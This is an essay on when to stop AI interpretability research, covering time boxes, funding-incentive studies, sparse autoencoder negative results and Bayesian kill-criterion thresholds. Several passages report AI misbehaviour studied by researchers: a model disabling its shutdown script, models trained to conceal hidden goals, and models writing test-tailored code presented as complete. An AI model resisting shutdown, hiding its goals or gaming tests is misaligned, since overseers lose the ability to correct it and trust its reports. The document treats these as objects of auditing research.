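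A time box supplies the limit that Feyerabend complained was missing. It is a convention about how people spend their time, so a team can stop when it ends without claiming to have refuted anything, and Laudan's distinction explains why that is consistent. But neither Lakatos nor Laudan tells us how long the period should be, and any limit a funder would tolerate would have been too short for Prout's hypothesis. A time box also doesn't settle who should bear the risk of waiting, although Lakatos's answer to Feyerabend suggests that researchers can be free to continue without obliging anyone else to pay for it.

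### What tolerance for failure buys

Economists have studied how people explore when they know someone may stop them. The theory comes from Gustavo Manso's 2011 paper *Motivating Innovation*, which models a worker choosing between a familiar method and an untested one. In a simplified version, a researcher has two attempts. The familiar method works 60 per cent of the time. There is a 45 per cent chance that the new method always works; otherwise, it never does.

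If the researcher uses the familiar method twice, she can expect 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 successes. Or she can try the new method first and return to the familiar one if it fails. This gives her a 45 per cent chance of two successes and a 55 per cent chance of one remaining attempt with the familiar method, for an expected 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23 successes. Exploring is slightly better, even though the first attempt is more likely to fail.

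Now suppose that her funder ends the project if the first attempt fails. The familiar method then gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 expected successes and the new one gives 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, so a rule meant to avoid waste has made the familiar method her better choice. Manso concluded that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give prompt feedback. It also helps if the funder can make a commitment that is nearly the reverse of a kill criterion, by promising in advance not to stop the work after a poor start, even when stopping would look efficient at the time.

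*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect among biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, typically supports a scientist for five years and lets them change direction freely. The standard grant from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasts three years and funds a particular project with deliverables fixed in advance. The study compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who had to win grants from elsewhere, chiefly the NIH. Because the scientists were not randomly assigned to funders, the analysis gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Hughes scientists, and compared how each person's output changed over time.

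The preferred estimate is that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and output of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. Hughes scientists also produced about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. We would expect both increases if the scientists were taking larger risks. The combination is harder to explain if Hughes simply picked the best people.

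Still, Hughes panels may be good at spotting scientists who are about to branch out anyway. Hughes scientists also had more generous budgets, and they did not publish more per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply beyond an elite group, or hold if a funder tried to give the same detailed feedback to many more people.

The two groups' output stayed close together for about three years after appointment and separated only after four or five, so a review at the end of the second year would have found no benefit. Hughes's first review is also more lenient than its second. About 15 per cent of scientists lost their appointments at the first, and 28 per cent of those who remained lost them at the second. How much a scientist had published made no detectable difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second. Anyone who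 lost an appointment received two more years of funding while winding down or looking for other support.

The study opens with Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two and strongly advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize. His story supports the exploratory objection less than it first appears to, because he knew from the start what success would look like and, by his own account, would have lost his funding if he had missed the deadline. The reviewers misjudged the odds, but a kill criterion with a four-year date would have let him finish.

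*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) provides a cleaner test of the threat of stopping, because it assigned people at random to different contracts. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing a location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different product, so people who moved there would usually have to experiment before they did as well as they would have with the recommended strategy.

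| Contract | People | Rounds away from the business district, first half | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the second ten rounds only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends early if first-half profits are too low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment to anyone stopped | 78 | 59% | 65% |

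People who lost no pay for failing in the first half and could profit in the second explored the most and usually found the school. Threatening to end their games early removed most of that advantage, even though their pay was otherwise identical. A payment of 250 experimental francs ($2.50) restored part of it. The last column leaves out people whose games ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at locations after ten rounds, the threat still did harm, but the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically clear.

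The experiment lasted an hour in a laboratory, with small sums of money at stake. A replication with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts was still under way in March 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments.

Ederer and Manso note that their result depends crucially on how much profit they required. People could reach that level by following the previous manager's advice, so the threat gave them a reason not to look elsewhere. A kill criterion will have the same effect if a team can meet it by refining its existing work. Suppose the six researchers must catch 80 per cent of familiar kinds of cheating by June or lose their project. Their obvious plan is to build a better probe and ignore the odd signals inside the model. A threshold that the familiar method can't meet might not discourage exploration in this way, but Ederer and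 Manso didn't test one. It is safer to avoid performance thresholds during exploration and to promise people another project if the exploration fails.

### Two weeks and then a test

A time box limits how long exploration lasts without setting a performance threshold. A Google DeepMind team that uses one advises starting in a setting that seems important from several points of view, such as concerning behaviour in real models, rather than in a toy system whose quirks may be peculiar to it. The researchers follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance, stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether they are in a rabbit hole. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and accepts that slow experiments or large groups need longer.

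At the end of the time box, the researchers look for an objective task that would show whether the insight is real. They can choose the task after having the insight, and it can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model. The team requires only that the test not consist purely of interpretability concepts. For example, if somebody claims to have found a model's internal representation of being tested, a change in the model's behavior is better evidence than a chart of when the representation is active. Ideally, the researchers discuss the result with someone outside the project. If they have no task and want to continue, they set one more time box, and after that they move to another approach or problem.

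One of the DeepMind team's examples shows how a task can emerge from exploration. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared such a model with its earlier version, word by word, and found that the two differed sharply in only a few places, mostly at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model backtracks to reconsider. When they inserted "Wait" themselves, the earlier version could continue quite well. This suggested that it could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test the idea, they had the earlier version write the text and used the trained model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. They could not have specified that test on the first day, because it depended on what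 they had found.

Choosing the task afterwards seems to invite the lucky successes that preregistration is meant to prevent. That risk is acceptable when the team is only deciding whether to spend a few more weeks, but the same result shouldn't be used to justify a year's funding for six people. Before committing to that, the team should write down a prediction and test it on a model or dataset that it didn't use during the exploration.

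The main text of the post recommends extending once at most, but a later passage is looser. It describes the two-week limit as a check-in, after which researchers may deliberately choose to continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. The strict version allows at most four weeks (two weeks plus an equal extension), which might well have ended the assistant-vector project too soon, since it took a month or two to find its main result. The loose version would have let that project continue, along with many that deserved to stop, because researchers rarely run out of ideas. A team adopting the procedure should decide at the start which version it means and whether the limit applies to one approach or to the whole problem. The DeepMind team is happy for people to spend two weeks on each of several approaches to the same hard problem.

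The team concedes that basic science may have heavier tails, in that a few undirected projects could produce insights that outweigh many failures, and that strict time boxes may lose some of those insights. Its members disagree about how much this matters, but they agree that part of the field should ideally do such work. They respond that curiosity already draws more researchers to it than its value justifies, and that researchers more often persist too long with an unproductive idea than give up too soon. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change of direction, Nanda argues that most things a researcher could try are not fruitful, so people need something to help them fail fast.

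They support this with experience rather than data, and the research on escalation of commitment is too mixed to settle it. The disagreement depends partly on how quickly good ideas show promise. In a year, a researcher can explore 26 ideas for two weeks each, or six or seven for eight weeks each. Suppose the ideas are equally likely to be good and eight weeks is always enough to recognise a good one. The researcher then finds more good ideas with the shorter period if more than a quarter of the good ones show promise within two weeks. But if the best ideas are also the slowest to show promise, as people who believe in heavy tails tend to think, the researcher could find more good ideas this way and still miss most of the value. The shorter period also loses its advantage when a researcher doesn't have 26 ideas worth trying.

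There is little reason to expect a deadline alone to make people work better. A well-known 2002 study reported that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else improved performance. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. If a time box helps, it is probably because the team has to make a decision at the end, so a team that lets the date pass without deciding has gained little.

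### Signs that an agenda is ready

A team is ready for a kill criterion when it can describe a result that would change its mind. One way to check is to have each member separately write down what the agenda predicts about an experiment nobody has run. If the six researchers all expect their features to work on unfamiliar kinds of cheating, they have a claim to test. If they write six different predictions, or if each can explain any outcome equally well, a criterion would test whichever interpretation happened to be written down.

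The team also needs to have run the simplest existing method on the same task, and to know roughly how much scores vary between runs and how long it takes to try an improvement. Without this experience, any threshold is a guess, and a team that misses it will object to it with some justification. It is also a good sign if a colleague from another group can run the test from written instructions. An agenda is still exploratory, however long it has been running, if only its inventors can tell whether the method worked.

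Researchers have reason to prepare kill criteria when other people start to risk more on their agenda, even if they see no other sign that it is ready. Two people following a hunch for a month can be vague about what would make them stop. Once they want to hire four more, or another team plans to build on their results, continuing an agenda that should be stopped would waste much more work. If they still can't write a criterion at that point, it is sensible to keep the project small until they can.

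A team that isn't ready can still commit to several things. A year before they wrote their kill criterion, the six might have written this:

> Two of us will spend the four weeks to 14 February looking at what changes inside a coding model when it cheats. Every Friday we will write down what we think the main idea is. On 14 February we will show a researcher from another group our best idea, with a prediction she can check without our tools. If we have no prediction, we may extend the work once, by four weeks. After that we will try a different approach, and after three approaches we will leave the question and join other projects. If a prediction holds on a model we have not examined, we will write a kill criterion before anyone else joins us.

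This commitment sets a date, an outside judge and a consequence, and leaves the measure, the baseline and the threshold for later. The two researchers have to make a prediction rather than reach a level of performance, so they gain nothing by retreating to a method that already works. They know they will have other projects to go to. Without the limit of three approaches, a series of time boxes can go on for years, even if each one is reasonable. As a similar safeguard, the DeepMind team advises people who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting to switch to work with a defined task, where they can build the skills that exploration needs.

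Sometimes a team reaches the end of its last extension with an idea it still believes in and no way to test it. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post proposed letting the team continue in this case if it can explain why a test should be hard to find for this particular problem and why further work is worthwhile without one. Someone from DeepMind replied that this seemed reasonable but set a high bar. The first explanation is more useful because it should name the obstacle, such as a kind of model that does not exist yet. The team can then write down what would remove the obstacle, put the work aside, and return to it when that happens.

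## Choosing a test: the case of sparse autoencoders

A team setting a kill criterion has to choose something to measure, but an agenda's central claim is usually too broad to test directly. The claim behind sparse autoencoders is that their features match the concepts a model uses closely enough for people to understand the model through them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the features with, so researchers mostly measured what they could calculate, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the model's internal activity.

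In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a harder test. The team derived a prediction from the claim, compared sparse autoencoders with a simple baseline, and cut back its work on autoencoders after the prediction failed. Other researchers questioned whether the test was fair, and their argument can help anyone choosing a test.

### From a claim to a prediction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the project in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They assumed that a method which will one day serve ambitious goals, such as discovering that a model is only pretending to be aligned, should let people do something new today. They already thought that current autoencoders were far from finding a true set of concepts, and weren't sure that such a set exists, but they thought a rough approximation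 might still be useful.

To find out, they looked for a task they could score objectively and describe without reference to interpretability. Other people had to care about the task, and autoencoders had to have a plausible advantage at it. Without that last condition, a failure would have meant very little.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. A linear probe can use every number in the model's internal activity, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. For example, if the harmless prompts include questions and the harmful ones are all commands, the probe may partly learn to detect commands. A probe that can use only a few autoencoder features is less likely to learn such patterns. If the features match real concepts, the probe should use ones like danger or violence, which should still work when the wording changes. The team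 therefore expected probes on a few features to generalize better than ordinary linear probes to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

The six researchers' prediction that their detector will catch unfamiliar kinds of cheating is a useful test because it could fail, and believers and sceptics expect different results. Predicting that the detector will catch the kinds of cheating it trained on would be a worse test. Even someone who thinks autoencoder features are meaningless would expect it to do that, since almost any classifier can learn its own training examples.

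### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google that anyone can download. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. The team added text to some requests, either to disguise a harmful request or to turn it into a harmless task, such as counting the words in it. Another 3,850 examples were "out of distribution", meaning that they differed systematically from the training data. They came from other datasets and included disguises and harmless tasks that the probes had not been trained on.

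The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kinds but, contrary to the team's prediction, their scores fell more than the linear probe's when the kinds of prompts changed.

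The original autoencoders had been trained on general text, so the team wondered whether they lacked features specific to chat. Fine-tuning them (training them further) on conversations with the model closed only about half the gap. Training autoencoders on chat from scratch instead made no clear difference, and neither did several other variations.

Some of the loss seems to have come from the autoencoder discarding information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of on the original, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by almost 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

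The design worked against autoencoders because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left no room for another method to beat it by a noticeable margin. A tie would still have been useful evidence, since the team was willing to count it as a good sign if autoencoders came close to the probe's score in a different way. But a team that wants a test its method can win should run the baseline first and make the task harder if the baseline already scores near the maximum.

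While looking through the autoencoder features, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating the two training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences in format before comparing the methods, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. They acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against autoencoders, though they think they might have found the problem in other ways given more time.

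### The same question on 113 datasets

A single task might have been a bad match for the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reduced this risk by collecting 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared autoencoder probes with five other ways of classifying the model's internal activity, including logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

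To imitate a practical decision, their main measure compared two imaginary users, one with only the ordinary methods and one who also had autoencoder probes. For each task, each user picked the method that did best on a validation set (examples held back for choosing between methods) and applied it to fresh test data. With plenty of clean data, the second user chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

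They had expected autoencoders to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they tried four:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as two training examples | No average gain from adding autoencoder probes |
| Unbalanced data | One class made up between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels were flipped at random | No meaningful improvement over logistic regression |
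| Shifted data | Test examples in another language or an altered form, on eight tasks | Logistic regression generalised better |

In the shifted condition, one task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature scored a nearly perfect 0.99 in English, on the same scale as before, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. It detected mainly the English words, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", had suggested a concept.

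The paper also shows how much the results depend on the baseline. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used the whole prompt instead of only its last token (the last word or piece of a word). When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes do this, the share of tasks on which they won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers gave those probes a good way to use the whole prompt too, the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7 per cent. A team that stopped before improving the ordinary probes could have honestly reported a ninefold improvement.

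This study and the DeepMind experiment reached similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both studies used Google's autoencoders for Gemma. But Kantamneni and colleagues also reproduced their core results on a Meta model with autoencoders from another group.

### How the team decided

Smith and colleagues found the probing result disheartening, but not enough to change direction on its own. Other groups had recently reported that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. The few clear successes were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. Each failure had a possible excuse, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method. What persuaded the team was how hard it seemed to be to find a convincing success. If autoencoders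 really were a big step forward, it reasoned, researchers should not have had to search so long for a task on which they beat the baseline. (How much several failures should count together depends on whether they share a cause.)

The team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It said it might return to that research if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the method's core problems. It did not say how much progress would be enough.

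Of the seven parts of a complete criterion, the project had a claim, a measure and a strong baseline. Its threshold was loose, because the autoencoders would ideally beat the baseline but could also pass by coming close to it while working differently. The team's account mentions no numerical pass mark, deadline or consequence published before the test, and the people who ran the test also judged it. The decision to cut back should therefore be recorded as one the team explained afterwards, not as a kill criterion that worked.

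The missing threshold probably didn't bias the result toward success. These researchers had built and released the autoencoders they were testing, so a flexible standard would have tempted them to find a success, yet they reported a failure. But the size of that failure is unclear. In their summary, they describe the 20-feature probes as distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, while in their detailed results they report that only a small gap generally remained with five or more features. If they had set a threshold beforehand, readers could tell whether the autoencoders had narrowly missed it or clearly failed.

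### Would a perfect autoencoder have passed?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the experiment but disputed what it tested. He thought that even if an autoencoder divided a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, probes on a few of its features might generalise no better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. This isn't really a claim about autoencoders, and he already considered the arguments for it fairly weak.

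Nanda replied that this experiment alone had not changed his mind. He had also considered the failures on other tasks, the faults that researchers kept finding in autoencoders, and the shortage of successes that didn't look contrived. He also defended the test, arguing that anyone who justifies autoencoders by their usefulness should expect them to work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a slightly worse score, but he thought a large gap meant that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or because the autoencoders were bad.

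Nanda concedes much of Marks's point in the first of his two explanations, since even a perfect autoencoder would lack a feature for a concept that the model doesn't have. The post also expresses confusion about whether even an ideal autoencoder should win. But Nanda was mainly deciding what his team should work on, and for that purpose it may not matter why a method fails at useful tasks. Marks was asking what the failure shows about the method. The same evidence can justify changing projects without settling the scientific question, much as Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it.

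Marks also thought some of this evidence should count against interpretability as a whole, not only against autoencoders. If people can do a job well without looking inside the model, there is less need for any tool that looks inside. He preferred a different kind of test, in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions from biographies but had come to rely on gender. They removed the features that seemed to be about gender, without using labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Few other methods can work under that restriction. But somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, which made him less confident that the method would work on a harder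 one.

### Leaving fewer excuses

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a hypothesis predicts nothing until a scientist combines it with other assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the rest of the theory. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions must be false, but the experiment doesn't identify which. A failed prediction therefore never refutes an agenda's central claim by itself, and a defender can always blame another assumption.

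Some excuses are much better than others, however, and a team can estimate how much they matter. Suppose the six researchers think there is a 50 per cent chance that their central claim is true. If it is false, they have a 20 per cent chance of passing the test by luck. If it is true and their other assumptions are sound, they have a 90 per cent chance of passing. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true should fall to

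(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent.

Now suppose the other assumptions are so doubtful that even a true claim would pass only half the time. The same failure leaves the probability at

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 38 per cent.

In the second case the team has spent just as much on the test and learned much less from it. The best time to work on the assumptions is before the test, when nobody knows yet which side will want the excuse. For the DeepMind experiment, the list might have looked like this:

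| Assumption | Excuse if it is false | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents harmful intent with a few of its own concepts | The features were fine, but the task used a human category | Predict something the model itself does, such as refusing a request |
| Classifiers that use a few true concepts generalise better | A perfect autoencoder would have lost too | Run the test on an artificial model whose true features are known |
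| These autoencoders represent the method fairly | Better training would have closed the gap | Let supporters choose the version before the test |
| The baseline leaves room to win | Nothing could have won | Run the baseline first |

A commenter in the same discussion as Marks suggested the first check. A model may have a concept of harm that differs slightly from the benchmark's. An autoencoder that accurately captured the model's concept would score lower on the benchmark, but it should predict well when the model will refuse. The team did a good deal to make the third assumption hold by fine-tuning and retraining its autoencoders.

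The second check is the most direct answer to Marks, and researchers have since tried something like it on other tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests commonly used to rank autoencoders. Three could also be run on an artificial model with 16,384 known features, where Chanin could build a perfect autoencoder by copying in the true features. One test, an automated relative of Marks's gender experiment, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 ordinary ones, so a team that failed it would have learned nothing about its method. Probing with a few features did best in the audit. Its scores rose fairly reliably with true quality, but most of the autoencoders scored above 0.99 on its easiest version despite wide differences in true quality.

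A test should also reject autoencoders whose features are largely arbitrary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which one part was fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on making targeted edits to a model (0.73 against 0.72). The features kept close to random values were only partly random, since they could still move somewhat towards real concepts. Even so, a team that used one of these scores as its test could have passed with largely arbitrary features.

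### Would success change your mind?

These checks show whether a test measures the method. A team also needs to know whether the test is relevant to its real goal. Google DeepMind suggests asking whether success on a proxy task would make the team believe it had made progress towards that goal. If not, the team needs a different task.

Reconstruction scores are a poor test of whether sparse autoencoders can make a model's internal activity interpretable. The DeepMind team took up autoencoders in the hope that they could do this for any internal activity. It says it learned little about whether that hope was justified in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the method. During that time researchers showed that autoencoders still worked on larger models and found designs that reconstructed the activity more accurately. But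 nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would allow people to do. The team thinks it would have struggled to reach any confident conclusion without proxy tasks. Korznikov and colleagues later found that three of four leading designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation in artificial data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

Researchers can restrict a proxy task to make it more like the real goal. For example, they can imitate the problem of overseeing a system cleverer than its overseers by showing a model's outputs only to a weaker model and not reading them themselves. When there is no good proxy using today's models, the DeepMind team thinks it is usually best to wait. Even a good proxy can stop measuring progress towards the goal once people optimise for it.

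The choice of baseline affects the answer too. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want interpretability methods to beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just other interpretability methods. In the DeepMind team's study of shutdown, a plain method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

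A baseline such as reading a model's written reasoning can also get weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tool that loses to this baseline on one model may beat it on the next, so a criterion should name the models to be used in the comparison.

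### The auditing game

Some researchers worry that proxy tasks reward narrow performance rather than understanding, which is the purpose of interpretability. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an experiment led by Marks, addresses this worry well. The researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to discover it, and three succeeded. The test has a known right answer, the teams can't adjust their explanations to fit it, and success would be a reason to think that people can find hidden goals in other models.

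The experiment still had a weakness. The teams could search a collection of training documents, a small fraction of which gave the goal away. Semantic search, a baseline that finds text by its meaning, did well at this without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind regards the experiment as great work, but doubts that such solutions would work on a real case, where the developers would not have planted the evidence. Marks took the result to mean that interpretability was less necessary for this task than he had thought.

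One remedy is to withhold the documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. AI agents using it did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the training data. Like sparse autoencoders, the system learns by reconstructing the activity, so reconstruction is fine as a training goal if researchers judge the result another way.

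Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one group of models that were secretly biased against AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools reached 14 or 15.

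One of the behaviours was very close to what the six researchers are looking for: the model wrote code tailored to the tests and presented it as a complete solution. The autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A criterion therefore has to specify whether it measures the evidence a tool produces or what an investigator manages to find with it. (The models had learned their behaviours through narrow training, which may make them easier to investigate than models that develop such behaviours by themselves.)

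The six could use these lessons to improve their own test:

> A colleague in another group will train a coding model to cheat in five ways that neither detector has seen, and will not tell us what they are. Before we start, she will try a linear probe and a second language model on the test. If either catches more than 90 per cent of the cheating, she will make the test harder. She will also try our detector with random features in place of the learned ones. If that version does as well as ours, we will not count a good score as support for our claim.

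### Autoencoders in 2026

The case for cutting back has become stronger in some ways since the DeepMind decision, but researchers have not abandoned the method. Anthropic was still developing new versions in June 2026, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a change to the training method to address the failure on unfamiliar prompts. The change raised probing scores on a small model by about 2 percentage points, which is encouraging but modest. Chanin found that, on one autoencoder, a difference between two single runs of a standard probing test was reliable only if it reached 3.5 points with one feature, or 1.2 points with five.

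A more basic challenge is that autoencoders may be unnecessary. Researchers use them because individual neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence of this mixing, and that people can understand most neurons directly. In one image model, ordinary design improvements made at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, autoencoders would be solving a problem that hardly exists, and better scores would not have revealed that.

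Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. But Lindsey mostly cites urgent safety work, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that models don't write down, so the change is weak evidence about autoencoders.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The stronger claim is that current autoencoders provide a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, and the evidence against it is now fairly strong. The weaker claim is that they help people notice things they wouldn't have thought to look for, as with the question marks in the DeepMind data. A probing contest hardly tests the weaker claim, because the researchers must already know what they are looking for. A better test would give two groups of investigators the same unfamiliar model and the same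 number of hours, let one group use autoencoders and the other only simpler tools, and count the real problems each group finds.

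## Setting the threshold and the deadline

A team that trusts its test still has to decide what score should end the agenda and how long to wait for that score. Arithmetic helps even when the inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses affect the decision.

Another hypothetical team is building a tool that finds a model's hidden goals from its internal activity. The team plans to test the tool after 12 months on 20 models that colleagues have secretly trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. The tool passes if it finds at least 12 of the 20 goals.

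To turn the result into a decision, the team needs to know the break-even probability, which is how likely success must be for the work to be worth continuing. If finishing would cost a tenth of what success is worth, the break-even probability is one in ten. The team also needs to know how far the result should move its estimate of success. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, using its prior estimate and how likely the result would be if the agenda works and if it doesn't. A result that is equally likely either way should leave the estimate unchanged, even if it is disappointing.

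### The twelve-month test

Suppose the team gives its agenda a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth as much as 50 researcher-years spent on the next most useful project, and the work left after the test would take 6 researcher-years that could otherwise go to that project. The break-even probability is 6 / 50, or 12 per cent.

The team also thinks that if the agenda works, the tool will pass the test 80 per cent of the time. If it doesn't work, the tool will still pass 30 per cent of the time, through luck or because planted goals are easier to find than real ones. Out of 100 agendas like this one, we would expect:

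| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda works | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Agenda doesn't work | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 40 that pass, 16 work, so a pass raises the chance of success to 40 per cent. Of the 60 that fail, only 4 work. In symbols, the chance after a fail is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 6.7 per cent.

The break-even of 12 per cent lies between these two figures, so the team should continue after a pass and stop after a fail. If both figures were on the same side of the break-even, the team might still learn something from the test, but the result wouldn't change its decision.

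Without the test, finishing the work has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 − 6 = 4. With it, the team continues only in the 40 per cent of cases where the tool passes, and the expected value is 0.4 × (0.4 × 50 − 6) = 5.6. The test is therefore worth running if it takes less than 1.6 researcher-years.

This rule wrongly stops 20 per cent of the agendas that would have worked and wrongly continues 30 per cent of those that wouldn't. Each false stop loses 50 − 6 = 44 researcher-years, while each false continuation wastes only 6. The rule is still worth following because it ends 56 agendas that would have failed for every 4 that would have worked, which saves 336 researcher-years and loses 176.

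The team can check some of its guesses. For example, it can estimate how often a useless tool would pass by running the test on a version with random features. The 20 per cent is harder to check, but the team can work out how much it matters. Anyone who started above about 32 per cent would still be above break-even after a fail and could reasonably want to continue. If two members disagree that much, they need to discuss it before the test, or they will have the same argument afterwards with more at stake.

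### When success is worth more

Now suppose success would be worth 100. The break-even probability falls to 6 per cent, but a single fail leaves a 6.7 per cent chance of success, which is too high to justify stopping. A team that stopped anyway would reduce its expected value from 14 to 13.6, so it would do better without the test.

It could run a second, independent test and stop only if the tool fails both. An agenda that works would fail twice only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and one that doesn't would fail twice 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). After two failures, the chance of success is therefore 2 per cent, well below break-even. This rule would stop far fewer agendas that work, but it would let 51 per cent of those that don't continue.

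The team could also keep a single test and lower the pass mark. The table below gives plausible pass rates for three pass marks and the expected value if the team stops after any fail.

| Goals the tool must find | Passes if agenda works | Passes if it doesn't | Chance of success after a fail | Expected value, success worth 50 | Expected value, success worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | – | 4.0 | 14.0 |
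| 8 of 20 | 95% | 60% | 3.0% | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| 12 of 20 | 80% | 30% | 6.7% | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| 16 of 20 | 50% | 10% | 12.2% | 3.9 | 8.9 |

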